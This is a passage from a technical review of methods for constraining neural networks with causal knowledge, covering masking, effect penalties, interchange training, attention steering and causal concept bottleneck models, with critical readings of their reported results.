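| 10,000 | 1.74 | 1.16 | 0.100 |
| 20,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 | below 0.001 |

At 100 rows, CASTLE's average error was 7.05, 2.4 times the injected network's, with a standard deviation of 12.81. Squared errors can't be negative, so a few runs with very large errors must have pulled the average up. The p-value of 0.123 means that if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight.

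The published conference paper nevertheless marks the gap with three stars, which denote a p-value below 0.001, and cites the online appendices for details of the test. A copy with those appendices contains both the stars and the p-value of 0.123. The abstract of *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks (with Appendices)* (2022) still included the 2.4-fold claim after Russo's last revision in August 2023.

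The mismatch between the stars and the p-values affects most of the house-price results. The paper's stars mark injection as significantly reducing the California error at 100, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rows, but the p-values show a significant reduction only at 2,000 and 5,000. On the Boston data, the error fell from 112.04 to 86.17 at 100 rows and from 21.95 to 20.45 at 500. Both reductions have stars, but their p-values are 0.167 and 0.384. Recalculating the tests from the printed averages and standard deviations gives the same test values as the appendix, so the stars are probably wrong.

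The 2.4-fold improvement would not have been useful even if the gap had been significant. The California data records house values in units of $100,000, with a variance of about 1.33. A model that always predicted the average price would have a mean squared error of about the same size. Both networks had larger errors than that at every size up to 5,000 rows. This comparison assumes that Russo and Toni left the prices in their original units, as the size of their Boston errors suggests. If they had rescaled the prices to a variance of 1, the networks would look even worse.

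With 20,000 rows, CASTLE finally predicted well, and the injected network lost its advantage. Its error was 55% higher than CASTLE's, a highly significant difference. Russo and Toni acknowledge in the appendices that every threshold they tried on the California data made predictions worse. Yet they also write that injection makes predictions at most 1% worse, which fits the HELOC results but not the 55% increase here.

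The reversal is to be expected once the unconstrained network trains properly. A mask can only restrict the network, and with enough data a network can learn to ignore an irrelevant feature without a mask. But more data won't bring back a useful feature that the mask has removed. So the more data a lender has, the less accuracy it can gain from an automatically chosen graph and the more it can lose if the graph is wrong.

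The paper's list of datasets gives 16,512 rows for California and 7,844 for HELOC, fewer than the largest samples in the results. These figures are probably the sizes of the training sets. The standard California dataset has 20,640 rows, and five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the data, which is exactly 16,512 rows.

### Simulated data with a known graph

None of the four real datasets comes with a true causal graph, so Russo and Toni could measure only accuracy on them. To check the arrows, they generated data from random DAGs with 10, 20 or 50 variables. The graphs had one, two or five arrows per variable, and the samples had between 50 and 500 rows per variable. They ran each combination ten times.

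In the main comparison, the researchers gave the injected network 20% of the true arrows, chosen at random, by forbidding the reverse of each. The baseline was CASTLE trained without any such knowledge, with its graph extracted by the same rule. The score was the percentage of arrows that matched the true graph.

The injected network was much less accurate on denser graphs. With one arrow per variable, it got about 75% of arrows right on average. With five, it got fewer than 40% right, even though Russo and Toni had supplied a fifth of the answers. An expert reviewing such a graph would have a lot to correct. Accuracy also fell on graphs with more than ten variables, though less for the injected network than for the baseline.

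More data helped up to a point. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Discovery and Injection for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2022), reported an average of about 60% with 300 rows per variable and no clear improvement beyond that. For the Adult data, which has fifteen variables, that would be 4,500 rows. With 100 rows per variable or fewer, the baseline fell below 40%.

Supplying arrows helped most when data were scarce. The gain in correct arrows was statistically significant at 50 rows per variable (p = 0.027) and at 100 (p = 0.015), but not at 200 or more. At the two smaller sizes, the gain was larger than the supplied arrows alone would explain, so supplying some arrows apparently helped the network find others. When Russo and Toni varied the amount of knowledge, supplying 10% of the arrows always produced this extra gain and supplying 50% never did. An expert with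 limited time might therefore do well to correct a few arrows that she is sure of.

The effect on prediction was weaker. Injection reduced the error by up to 15% when there were fewer than 200 rows per variable, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. The 2022 version reported no significance tests and concluded that injection could improve prediction with this little data, whereas the 2023 paper concludes only that injection did not make prediction worse.

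Two design choices affect the recovery scores in opposite directions. Russo and Toni picked the threshold that gave the fewest mismatches with the true graph, for both the baseline and the injected network. Analysts can't do that with real data, so they should expect a worse first graph than these scores suggest. Russo and Toni also standardised the simulated variables, which removes a clue that can make causal discovery look easier than it is. They call their scores conservative for that reason.

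Russo and Toni also tried smaller networks with a single hidden layer. These generally predicted the target better but recovered fewer of the true arrows. This finding undermines the first test on the real datasets, where they chose each graph by its predictive accuracy. A threshold that improves prediction may produce a less accurate causal graph. The Adult graph, which has arrows from income to age and sex, is a plausible example.

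The researchers tested resistance to noise by adding columns of random numbers, equal in number to 20% of the variables in the graph, and found no significant change in either prediction or recovery. These columns are unrelated to the other variables, so they do little to help a network predict the target. The simulations did not cover features that stand in for a forbidden one, as "husband" does for sex, which are a harder case because they do help predict the target.

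### Tests with experts

No outside expert took part in any of these experiments. Russo and Toni acted as the experts on the Adult data, and the simulations used the true graph in place of an expert, so the simulated expert was never wrong. A real analyst might forbid an arrow that exists, and because the method guarantees that the network will follow her edits, it would also enforce her mistake. In the 2022 version, Russo and Toni acknowledge that their method trusts the experts, and they leave cases of misplaced trust to future work.

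The 2023 paper also leaves user studies for later. Russo and Toni want to find out how well experts understand and contest a model's outputs, and how the graph's presentation affects this. They intend the method for a panel of experts who revise the graph over several rounds, but it doesn't yet have a way to combine conflicting opinions. Their experiments don't show whether a lender's analysts would notice the wrong arrows among 46, or whether two analysts would return the same graph.

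Later research has extended parts of the idea. *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* tests injection in a different kind of network, which has a neuron for each variable in the graph, and adds causal knowledge in stages to measure its effect on prediction. *Argumentative Causal Discovery* (Russo, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) combines causal theory with assumption-based argumentation, a formal system for reasoning from assumptions that may conflict, to learn graphs that reflect the dependencies in the data. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) adds language models to this approach, and *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) addresses the correction of discovered graphs. Better graphs would give analysts fewer arrows to reject, but a lender would still need to test how the network performs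 after analysts edit the arrows pointing to income.

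## Specifying the effects a network should have

An arrow from savings to loan repayment lets a network use savings to predict repayment, but it doesn't limit how. The network can still predict that people with more savings are less likely to repay. A credit analyst who approves the arrow usually also knows the direction of the effect, and may know roughly how large it is or whether it levels off. Some researchers therefore constrain a network's behaviour as well as its connections.

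Specifying an effect makes most sense when the training data are misleading. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts body mass index (BMI) from calorie intake, miles run per week and other habits. If everyone in the training data is a fit runner who eats a lot, the network may learn that eating more lowers BMI. A nutritionist can supply the missing fact that eating more raises BMI. Deleting the arrow from calories to BMI would be a mistake, because calories do affect BMI. Collecting more data on similar runners wouldn't help either.

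Experts can have this kind of knowledge without a full graph. Randomised trials have found U-shaped effects for cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure, and economists expect each extra worker to add less to a factory's output than the last. Unlike masking, specifying an effect can also make a network use a cause it has missed. If a physician requires the predicted risk of lung cancer to rise with smoking by a stated amount, a network that ignores smoking fails the requirement.

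### Direct and total effects

Kancheti and colleagues call their method CREDO, short for "causal regularization using domain priors". A prior here is a property that an expert believes the true effect has, such as being zero, always positive or U-shaped. CREDO compares this prior with the effect the network has learned. The inputs are the only causes of a network's prediction, and the modeller can see all of them, so no hidden common cause can distort the measurement of the learned effect.

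To measure the direct effect of calories, the modeller sets calorie intake to 2,500 for everyone in the data, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the predictions. She repeats this with a baseline of 2,000 and subtracts the second average from the first. The total effect also includes how calories affect the predictions by changing other inputs. To calculate it, she needs to know which inputs change and by how much.

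Confusing direct and total effects can make predictions worse. Suppose a drug lowers patients' BMI by 1 point directly and by another 0.5 points by leading them to exercise more. An ordinary trial would find the total effect of 1.5 points. If the modeller enforces 1.5 as the direct effect in a network that also takes exercise as an input, the network counts the effect of exercise twice and predicts a fall of 2 points.

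Kancheti and colleagues could enforce total effects only on four synthetic datasets with known causal graphs. On eight real datasets, they enforced direct effects. For real data, CREDO therefore needs direct effects, which an expert is less likely to know from a trial than total effects.

### A penalty on the wrong slope

CREDO works with slopes, which show how much the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. This makes the choice of baseline irrelevant. For each row of the training data, the method adds up the gaps between the network's slopes and the expert's:

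gap = |network's slope for input 1 − expert's slope for input 1| + |network's slope for input 2 − expert's slope for input 2| + …

The sum includes only inputs for which the expert has given a prior. The method subtracts a tolerance ε from each row's gap, counts any negative result as zero and averages over the rows to get the penalty. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

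Suppose the nutritionist wants a slope of 0.5 for calories and −0.3 for miles run, with both inputs standardised, and the modeller sets ε to 0.1 and λ to 2. The training data contain two people:

| Person | Network's slope for calories | Network's slope for miles | Gap | Gap above tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Non-runner | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | 0 |

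The penalty is the average of 0.7 and 0, or 0.35, and it adds 0.7 to the loss. If training raises the runner's calorie slope from −0.2 to 0.3, the penalty adds only 0.2. This change lowers the total loss unless it increases the prediction error by 0.5 or more.

An expert who knows only the shape of an effect does not have to specify the exact slope. The modeller picks a simple formula, such as a straight line for a steady increase, tries 10 to 20 values for its slope and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data. So even if the nutritionist said only that BMI rises with calories, the network has to match one particular rate of increase.

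The penalty is also stricter than a requirement on the average effect. If the calorie slope were 0.2 for runners and 0.8 for non-runners, the average would be the required 0.5, but both groups would have a gap of 0.3. CREDO therefore discourages the network from learning that calories affect some people more than others, even when they do.

In another respect the penalty is too lax, because it checks slopes only at the values in the data. If a column records sex as 0 or 1, the network's output could be flat near both values and still jump between them. To detect such a jump, the modeller should also switch the value in each row and compare the predictions.

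### What the penalty changed

Kancheti and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the penalty. These are some of their results for direct effects:

| Prediction task | Required effects | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grape yield (synthetic) | None for potassium or polyphenols; falls with acid | 82.95% | 82.60% |
| Reoffending within two years | None for race | 67.90% | 67.09% |
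| Good car mileage | Falls with engine displacement, horsepower and weight | 88.05% | 87.34% |
| High Boston house price | Falls with crime and nitric oxides; rises with rooms | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Income above $50,000 | None for race or sex; rises with hours and capital gains; peaks at about age 50 | 80.72% | 81.2% |

Without the penalty, the network trained on the car data wrongly learned that a larger engine improves mileage. The penalty raised the correlation between the learned and required curves for this effect from −0.95 to 0.98. On the income data, it reduced the average error in the effect of sex from 0.321 to 0.005. But for the real datasets, the researchers chose the required curves themselves, so the results show that the penalty enforces a prior but do not show that the prior is true.

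The penalty also made the car network more resistant to noise. With strong random noise added to the test inputs, accuracy was 80% with the penalty and 68% without it. All the accuracies in that test are multiples of 1/79, so the test set probably contained 79 cars, which would make the gap nine cars. With weak noise, the penalised network classified one fewer car correctly. On the grape data, the gains were between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points.

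Small slopes could explain this robustness more simply than the causal relationships that Kancheti and colleagues credit. Noise in an input moves the prediction less when the slope is small, so any penalty that shrinks slopes can help, whether or not the prior is correct. The researchers compared CREDO only with an unpenalised network in this test. A network with equally small but wrong slopes would have been a better comparison.

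The researchers did test wrong priors on clean data. One network predicted how much medical care people would use, and its accuracy was 86.27% without the penalty and 86.04% when the prior required race to have no effect. When the prior instead required race to have a strong effect in either direction, accuracy fell to between 83.4% and 85%. The worst of these priors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, as much as the sensible priors did on the Boston data. An expert therefore can't tell from the loss of accuracy alone whether her prior is wrong.

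In a simulation with a true slope of 2, specifying the correct slope gave the highest accuracy, 87.6%. But specifying a slope of 1 gave 86.95%, almost the same as the 87% without any penalty. On heart-disease data, CREDO could make the effect of cholesterol in the network match any of several slopes. Kancheti and colleagues assume that priors are correct and leave checking them to future work.

### A neuron for each variable

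The causality-informed neural network (CINN) in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* constrains both connections and effects. An algorithm from the NOTEARS family proposes a DAG, then experts delete invalid arrows and add ones they have evidence for. The modeller then builds a network with one neuron for each variable, ordered as in the graph. For the Asia model, smoking would come first, bronchitis and lung cancer next, and breathlessness last.

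The network has to predict the intermediate variables as well as the final one, so it can't achieve a low loss by predicting breathlessness accurately from a "bronchitis" neuron whose value is unrelated to bronchitis. Experts can also specify, qualitatively or quantitatively, how one variable should affect another, and the modeller adds these relationships to training as constraints.

Because the loss has so many terms, an adjustment that improves one prediction may make another worse. CINN uses a method called projection of conflicting gradients, which removes the part of each adjustment that works against another. Suppose the adjustment for the bronchitis error changes two weights by (1, 0), and the adjustment for the cancer error changes them by (−1, 1). The first entries conflict, so the method reduces the second adjustment to (0, 1), which no longer undoes the first.

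The paper's ablation study, which adds this knowledge in stages, found that the expert-corrected graph and the quantitative relationships both significantly improved predictions across a range of public datasets. This result addresses a gap in Russo and Toni's experiments, where the contested arrows could hardly affect the income prediction. But like their tests on real data, the study measures predictive accuracy, not whether the graph's arrows are right.

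### Swapping values between two patients

Penalising slopes controls how an output responds to its inputs, but not how the network calculates the response. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, also constrains the intermediate steps. It needs a full SCM, with equations as well as arrows. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) describes the procedure and applies it to type 1 diabetes, in which patients have to inject insulin.

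1. The modeller assigns each variable in the causal model to a part of the network.
2. She runs the network on two patients, the base and the source.
3. She runs the base patient again, but replaces the values in one part of the network with those from the source patient.
4. She makes the same swap in the causal model and calculates the outcome.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to that outcome.

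Suppose a simple causal model starts from a blood glucose level of 120 mg/dL, adds the effect of a meal and subtracts the effect of insulin. For the base patient, the meal adds 90 and insulin removes 50, which gives 160. In the source patient, insulin removes 80, so the causal model predicts 120 + 90 − 80 = 130 for the base patient with the source patient's insulin effect. If the network outputs 150 when it receives the source patient's values in its "insulin" part, the error is 20. Training reduces errors like this over many pairs of patients and many variables.

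If the total error over all these swaps reaches zero, the network's internal computation matches the causal model, even though the network has many more parts. Otherwise, the modeller can see which variables have the largest errors and tell the physician which mechanisms the network has failed to learn. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model is flawed, the network will learn its flaws.

The researchers' causal model was a simulator of glucose and insulin that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It has 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver, and the network had a module for each. The full simulator calculates these variables step by step through time. To get a directed acyclic graph (DAG) that predicts glucose in a single step, the researchers removed the time steps and deleted the terms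 that created two feedback loops.

The network trained on 160 simulated patients, with 40 more used for validation and the simulator's 30 original virtual patients used for testing. It predicted blood glucose after breakfast from 20 measurements, including insulin dose and carbohydrate intake. Interchange training reduced the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, by about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 23 mg/dL at 45. The gains were smaller at 60 and 120 minutes. Results also varied less between training runs.

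Patients' glucose levels typically range from 40 to 400 mg/dL, so these are substantial improvements. But the simulator supplied both the patients and the causal model, so the supposed expert was almost perfectly informed. The swaps also add a lot of training data. The 160 patients form more than 25,000 ordered pairs, and for each swap the simulator provides an outcome that ordinary training would never use. Geiger and colleagues found that interchange training beat ordinary data augmentation on vision and language tasks, but it isn't clear how much of the glucose result comes from the causal structure.

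The researchers used the 2008 version of the simulator because later versions had no academic licence. The 2008 version is known not to reproduce the rate of dangerously low glucose seen in clinical trials, and a network that matched it perfectly would have the same fault. A physician who spotted the problem would have to correct the simulator's equations, which is much harder than deleting an arrow from a causal graph.

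### Steering a pretrained model

All the methods so far change a network's weights. This is awkward for a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, which its developers train once on a huge number of artificial tables. The user gives it a new table, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to apply a causal graph to TabPFN without changing its weights.

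TabPFN uses attention, which gives each feature a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The shares determine how much the prediction draws on each feature. Li and colleagues add a constant γ to the scores of features that the graph favours. If four features have equal scores, each has a share of 25%. Adding a γ of 2 to one score raises that feature's share to about 71% and lowers the others to about 10% each. Steering has no effect if the graph favours all four, because their shares stay at 25%.

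The favoured features can be the outcome's ancestors (its direct and indirect causes) or its Markov blanket (its parents, its children and the children's other parents). The blanket contains everything in the graph that is useful for predicting the outcome. Li and colleagues found that ancestors worked better when the relationship between features and outcome changed, and the blanket worked better when only the mix of patients changed. To choose between them, a user therefore needs to know what kind of distribution shift to expect.

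On 144 simulated causal models with such shifts, steering raised the AUC by 0.011 on average, and by 0.029 when the researchers could tune γ on data with the same kind of shift as the test. Steering towards a random graph gave no gain, and the benefit grew as the researchers supplied more of the true graph. This is better evidence that the graph itself helps than CREDO's noise test, because it includes a control with a wrong graph.

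Steering hardly improved predictions for real patients. Li and colleagues tested it on two groups with spinal cord injuries from one Swiss centre. For three surgical complications, the AUC changed by no more than 0.006, and the tuning procedure usually chose a γ near zero. For length of stay, they measured R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. In the surgical group, steering all 87 available features towards the blanket raised R² by 0.029 with γ fixed at 2, but by a statistically insignificant 0.009 when the procedure chose γ from the training data. In the other group, steering lowered R² by 0.020.

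Favouring the wrong set of features can make predictions worse. In the surgical group, this happened to predictions of length of stay when the researchers steered towards ancestors instead of the blanket. Steering can also change which features a model relies on without improving its predictions. For osteomyelitis, a bone infection, steering raised the importance of ancestors relative to other features from 2.7 to 4.2, while the AUC fell by 0.001.

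An expert can't use this method to forbid a feature. In the example above, each feature outside the favoured set keeps a share of about 10%. A larger γ would shrink that share, but information from those features may still affect the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, Li and colleagues steer only the last few layers, and the information may have entered the prediction in earlier ones. The favoured features may also carry some of it.

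### Giving the model a graph as input

A model's developers can instead train it to read a graph. Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, built a relative of TabPFN that takes a table and an optional causal graph. During training on simulated data, they supplied the true graph half the time and left it out the other half. These are its mean squared errors, with lower figures being better:

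| Test data | Type of question | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated systems of an unfamiliar kind | Observational | 0.537 | 0.538 |
| | Interventional | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| | Counterfactual | 0.607 | 0.572 |
| Amazon sales | Observational | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| | Interventional | 0.455 | 0.463 |
| | Counterfactual | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| Law school admissions | Observational | 0.873 | 0.872 |
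| | Interventional | 0.904 | 0.896 |
| | Counterfactual | 0.124 | 0.145 |

On the simulated systems, the graph reduced error by 3% for interventional questions and 6% for counterfactual ones. It made no real difference to ordinary prediction, as expected, since the direction of an arrow matters mainly when somebody intervenes. The benefit was less consistent on the other two datasets, and the graph increased the counterfactual error for law school admissions by 17%.

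Zhu and colleagues prove that giving an ideal model the true graph can only improve its predictions, on average over the systems that the developers simulate. A real model can do worse with a graph on a particular dataset, as the law school result shows. The proof doesn't cover wrong graphs, and the main tests supply either the true graph or none. Since every graph in training was correct, the model had no opportunity to learn when to rely less on one.

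Partial graphs are also a problem, because the model represents a missing arrow as a zero and an unknown graph as all zeros. An analyst who supplies the five arrows she is sure of therefore appears to deny all the others. In Russo and Toni's method, she can mark a pair of variables as undecided.

### What each constraint guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | How an expert withdraws a correction |
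|---|---|---|
| Masking | The network can't use a forbidden input directly | Free the weights and retrain |
| CREDO | Nothing; training brings the slopes closer to the required ones | Drop the prior and retrain |
| CINN | Connections follow the graph, but stated effects may hold only roughly | Change the connections or drop the constraint, then retrain |
| Interchange training | The network matches the causal model only if the swap error is zero | Correct the causal model, recalculate the swapped outcomes and retrain |
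| Attention steering | Nothing; favoured features gain influence | Set γ to zero or change the favoured set |
| Graph as input | Nothing; the model may make little use of the graph | Edit the graph and predict again |

Unlike a mask, a penalty is weighed against the prediction error, so the network can violate the expert's prior wherever doing so improves its predictions enough. The expert therefore has to measure the learned effects after training, preferably on new data, because CREDO checks slopes only on the training rows.

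An expert who needs to guarantee the direction of an input's effect can ask for a different kind of network. Kancheti and colleagues cite a 1998 design that allows only positive weights in the first layer and then takes maximums and minimums, so that the output can't fall when an input rises. This would suit a lender who must never lower an applicant's score because she has more savings. The design can't enforce a U-shaped effect or an effect of a particular size.

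Withdrawing a correction is harder with methods that retrain the network. Suppose an analyst forbids five relationships and later decides that the second was legitimate. By then the rest of the network has adapted to all five corrections, for instance by relying more on a substitute such as household relationship. Removing one mask or penalty leaves those adjustments in place until the modeller retrains. The modeller should keep the original network and a list of corrections, so that she can retrain from the original with only the other four.

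Attention steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so setting γ to zero restores the original model. The analyst can try a correction on a few applicants, compare the predictions and remove the correction within minutes. But the lender can switch it off just as easily after she has approved the model, and she would find no trace of this in the weights.

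## Placing the causal graph between human concepts

The methods described so far work best on data whose columns already mean something to an expert, such as age, calories or insulin dose. A chest X-ray may instead consist of a million pixels. A radiologist could not contest a graph connecting them because she could not judge whether its arrows are right, since the same pixel can show a rib in one patient and lung tissue in the next.

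In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) make this argument with a network that labels people in photographs as doctors. Brightening one pixel reveals little about whether the network relies on gender or race. Testing for reliance on gender requires changing the gender and seeing whether the label changes, which is possible only if the model has a variable for gender. The same holds for the voltages in a heart recording.

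A graph of concepts also lets an expert dispute the values of its variables, which are treated as given in a graph of table columns. If a model labels a patient's heart as enlarged, a radiologist can look at the X-ray and disagree. She can separately dispute what the model infers from an enlarged heart. If the model calculates its answer from these concepts, she is contesting the calculation itself. An explainer trained to imitate a finished network may not reflect the network's calculation, because two models can make the same predictions in different ways.

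### The flat bottleneck

The starting point is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2020. An encoder, usually a large neural network, predicts the probability of each concept from the image. A second, simpler part then predicts the output from those probabilities. Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the output. During use, a physician can replace a wrong concept value, and the model recalculates its output.

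The usual CBM has a flat graph, with an edge from each concept to the output but none between concepts. Dominici and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose model treats smoking and various illnesses as separate influences on the premium. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in this model leaves the illnesses unchanged.

The full Asia model of lung disease shows how far a flat graph can be from the true one. It has eight variables and eight arrows, two of which point to breathlessness. A flat model that predicts breathlessness has seven arrows, one from each of the other variables. Five of those are false, and six of the eight true arrows are missing, which gives the 11 errors that De Felice and colleagues report for the flat model.

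### Calculating concepts from their parents

Causal Concept Graph Models (Causal CGMs) and Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models (C²BMs) keep the encoder but calculate most concepts from their parents. They differ mainly in where the graph comes from.

A Causal CGM can learn its graph during training. For each concept, the encoder produces a probability p and two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe the concept in more detail. One embedding stands for the concept being present and the other for its being absent. The model blends them:

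concept's representation = p × (embedding if present) + (1 − p) × (embedding if absent)

During training, the model holds two copies of every concept and predicts each concept in the second set from the others in the first. Having two sets means that "wearing lipstick" can help predict "heavy makeup" and vice versa without creating a loop. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, drops the weak ones and penalises cycles much as NOTEARS does. If a few weak cycles survive, the model removes their weakest arrows. It can then work through the graph in order, predicting the concepts without parents from the image, then their children, and so on down to the output.

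The learned graph often doesn't match the world, and Dominici and colleagues don't claim that it does. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with facial attributes, one learned graph had arrows from lipstick and heavy makeup to being male, so the model inferred that a person was male from the absence of both. An expert would object to those arrows for the same reason a credit analyst objects to an arrow from income to sex. On dSprites, a set of simple images in which an object's shape helps determine its size, the learned graph had an arrow from size to shape. The researchers want a transparent model, whether or not it is reliable. Users who also want reliability can fix some arrows using domain expertise and let training determine the rest, or supply a whole graph from a causal discovery algorithm.

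De Felice and colleagues want a reliable model, so a C²BM needs its graph before training. Experts can supply the graph, but the researchers used a discovery algorithm that leaves an arrow's direction open when the data don't determine it. For each open arrow, they gave a language model relevant documents, asked about the arrow ten times, and took the most common answer. The resulting graph for Asia had one wrong arrow.

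A C²BM calculates each concept as a weighted sum of its parents:

breathlessness = θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × lung cancer

The weights vary from patient to patient because a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights for another calculation) computes them from the encoder's embedding for breathlessness. The physician can therefore see how much each disease contributed to a patient's prediction, but not why the hypernetwork produced those weights.

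### One correction in a medical graph

Suppose that a C²BM uses the four-variable version of the smoking graph. For one patient, with invented weights and with constants added to make the figures realistic, its equations are:

- bronchitis = 0.3 + 0.3 × smoking
- lung cancer = 0.01 + 0.09 × smoking
- breathlessness = 0.1 + 0.6 × bronchitis + 0.3 × lung cancer

The encoder gives the patient only a 10% chance of being a smoker. The physician knows that he smokes, and later she examines him and rules out bronchitis:

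| Concept | Model's first prediction | After she corrects smoking | After she also corrects bronchitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Bronchitis | 33% | 60% | 0% |
| Lung cancer | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Breathlessness | 30% | 49% | 13% |

Her first correction changes three other predictions. In a flat model, it would have left bronchitis at 33% and lung cancer at 2%. Her second correction changes only breathlessness, because corrections only travel down the arrows.

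That one-way rule is right for an intervention but can be wrong for a diagnosis, because a physician who corrects a value has usually learned something about the patient without changing him. In the earlier example, where half of all patients smoked, learning that a patient has bronchitis raises his chance of lung cancer from 5.5% to 7%. A C²BM treats the physician's correction as an intervention, so it leaves that chance at 5.5%.

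A stochastic CBM, which learns how concepts vary together, would make the upward update. De Felice and colleagues criticise it for changing concepts that are merely correlated with the corrected one. The criticism is fair if the physician wants to know what treating bronchitis would do, but the correlation is useful evidence for diagnosing a patient. De Felice and colleagues corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards, so their tests would rarely reveal the difference. Once a concept's causes are known, learning its value has the same implications for everything else as setting it, provided no common cause is missing from the graph.

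### What the tests found

The first question for these models is whether the graph costs accuracy. De Felice and colleagues compared C²BMs with flat CBMs and with an ordinary network that predicts only the output. These are some of their results, with the linear version of the flat model:

| Prediction task | Ordinary network | Flat CBM | C²BM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness (Asia) | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
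| Blood pressure (Alarm, a patient-monitoring model) | 62.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Collapsed lung (chest X-rays) | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Mouth slightly open (CelebA) | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Breathlessness, some concepts removed | 71.0% | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Blood pressure, some concepts removed | 62.8% | 52.7% | 60.5% |

The C²BM roughly matched the ordinary network on the first four tasks. But the medical tests were less realistic than they sound. Asia and Alarm are simulations, and Chen and Zhao (2026) explain in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that the input for Asia is a compressed code of the concept labels themselves. The X-rays were real, but their only human label was for collapsed lung. The other concepts were proposed by a language model and labelled by a model trained to match images with text.

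Causal CGMs with learned graphs lost slightly more accuracy. Averaged over concepts and output, they scored 78.2% on CelebA, compared with 79.6% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 93.3% and 94.9%. Both gaps are larger than the one-percentage-point gap that Dominici and colleagues give as an example of competitive performance.

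The causal models had a clearer advantage when concepts were corrected. Dominici and colleagues distorted the inputs to make the models err, then replaced wrong concept values with the true labels. On CelebA, seven corrections raised a Causal CGM's accuracy on the remaining variables by about 15 percentage points. The flat models needed every concept corrected to gain as much. This measure favours a causal graph, since a correction in a flat model can't improve any other concept. But on the output alone, Causal CGMs still needed only three or four corrections to achieve similar gains, while the flat models needed ten or eleven.

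The researchers corrected the worst-predicted concepts first in the flat models and the concepts with the most descendants first in Causal CGMs, which makes the models harder to compare. De Felice and colleagues used the same top-down order for every model and also found that C²BMs gained more from fewer corrections. Both studies used the dataset's labels in place of an expert, so every correction was right.

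Both groups also tested whether a user can cut one concept's influence on another. In the CelebA experiment by De Felice and colleagues, an invented hiring rule made attractiveness affect whether an applicant counted as "qualified", which affected whether she should be hired. Once the researchers fixed "qualified" at one value, varying attractiveness no longer changed the C²BM's hiring prediction. In the linear flat model, the effect of attractiveness rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because attractiveness had its own arrow to the output.

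A causal graph guarantees that result, because when the only variable between two others is fixed, a change in one can't reach the other. The test therefore confirms that the software follows its graph. For the pair of CelebA attributes that Dominici and colleagues tested, the effect in the Causal CGM with a learned graph was only 0.04% even before they blocked it, compared with 5.58% in the flat model.

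### Weighing the graph against the image

When a physician corrects smoking, the graph implies a new probability of bronchitis for smokers in general, but the X-ray may contain evidence about this patient's lungs. Chen and Zhao propose a way to combine the two. Their causal neural probabilistic circuit (CNPC) has a neural network that predicts each concept from the image. It also has a circuit of additions and multiplications, built from the causal graph, that calculates exact probabilities after an intervention. The circuit ignores the image, and the network's predictions for the other concepts ignore the correction. A CNPC multiplies their probabilities, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

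combined probability ∝ (network's probability)^(1−α) × (circuit's probability)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the model rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network estimates a 20% chance of bronchitis from the X-ray, while the circuit gives 60% for a smoker. If we consider bronchitis alone, the combined probability is 30% when α is 0.3 and 56% when α is 0.9.

On ordinary test images, all the models performed similarly, except that the CNPC did best at adding two handwritten digits. The gaps were larger when Chen and Zhao turned the images upside down, which reduced the network's accuracy on individual digits from over 92% to below 20%. The CNPC then beat the next-best model by 23% on the digit task after one correction, and led by 24% on CelebA after two corrections.

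Much of that gain came from ignoring a network that no longer worked. On upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α approached 1, where the image has no influence on the uncorrected concepts. On ordinary images, the best α was 0.3. The researchers fixed α at 0.9 for all the altered images, so a hospital would need to know its scans had changed before it could choose the better setting. The method also assumes that the graph is known and omits no common causes, and that the concepts contain everything in the image relevant to the output.

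### Correcting one patient or every patient

All the corrections above apply to a single case. If the encoder misses the next smoker too, the physician has to make the same correction again, because her first one didn't change the model. But editing the graph changes how the model handles every patient. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between concept interventions and model interventions.

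The two kinds of correction fix different mistakes. A model that labels a smoker as a non-smoker may still have a perfect graph. But if the graph has an arrow from breathlessness to smoking, correcting one patient's smoking status won't remove that arrow for the next patient. A physician who records her corrections can often tell which problem she has. If she repeatedly has to correct the value for lung cancer even though the values of all its parents were right, the fault is probably in the arrows or the equation.

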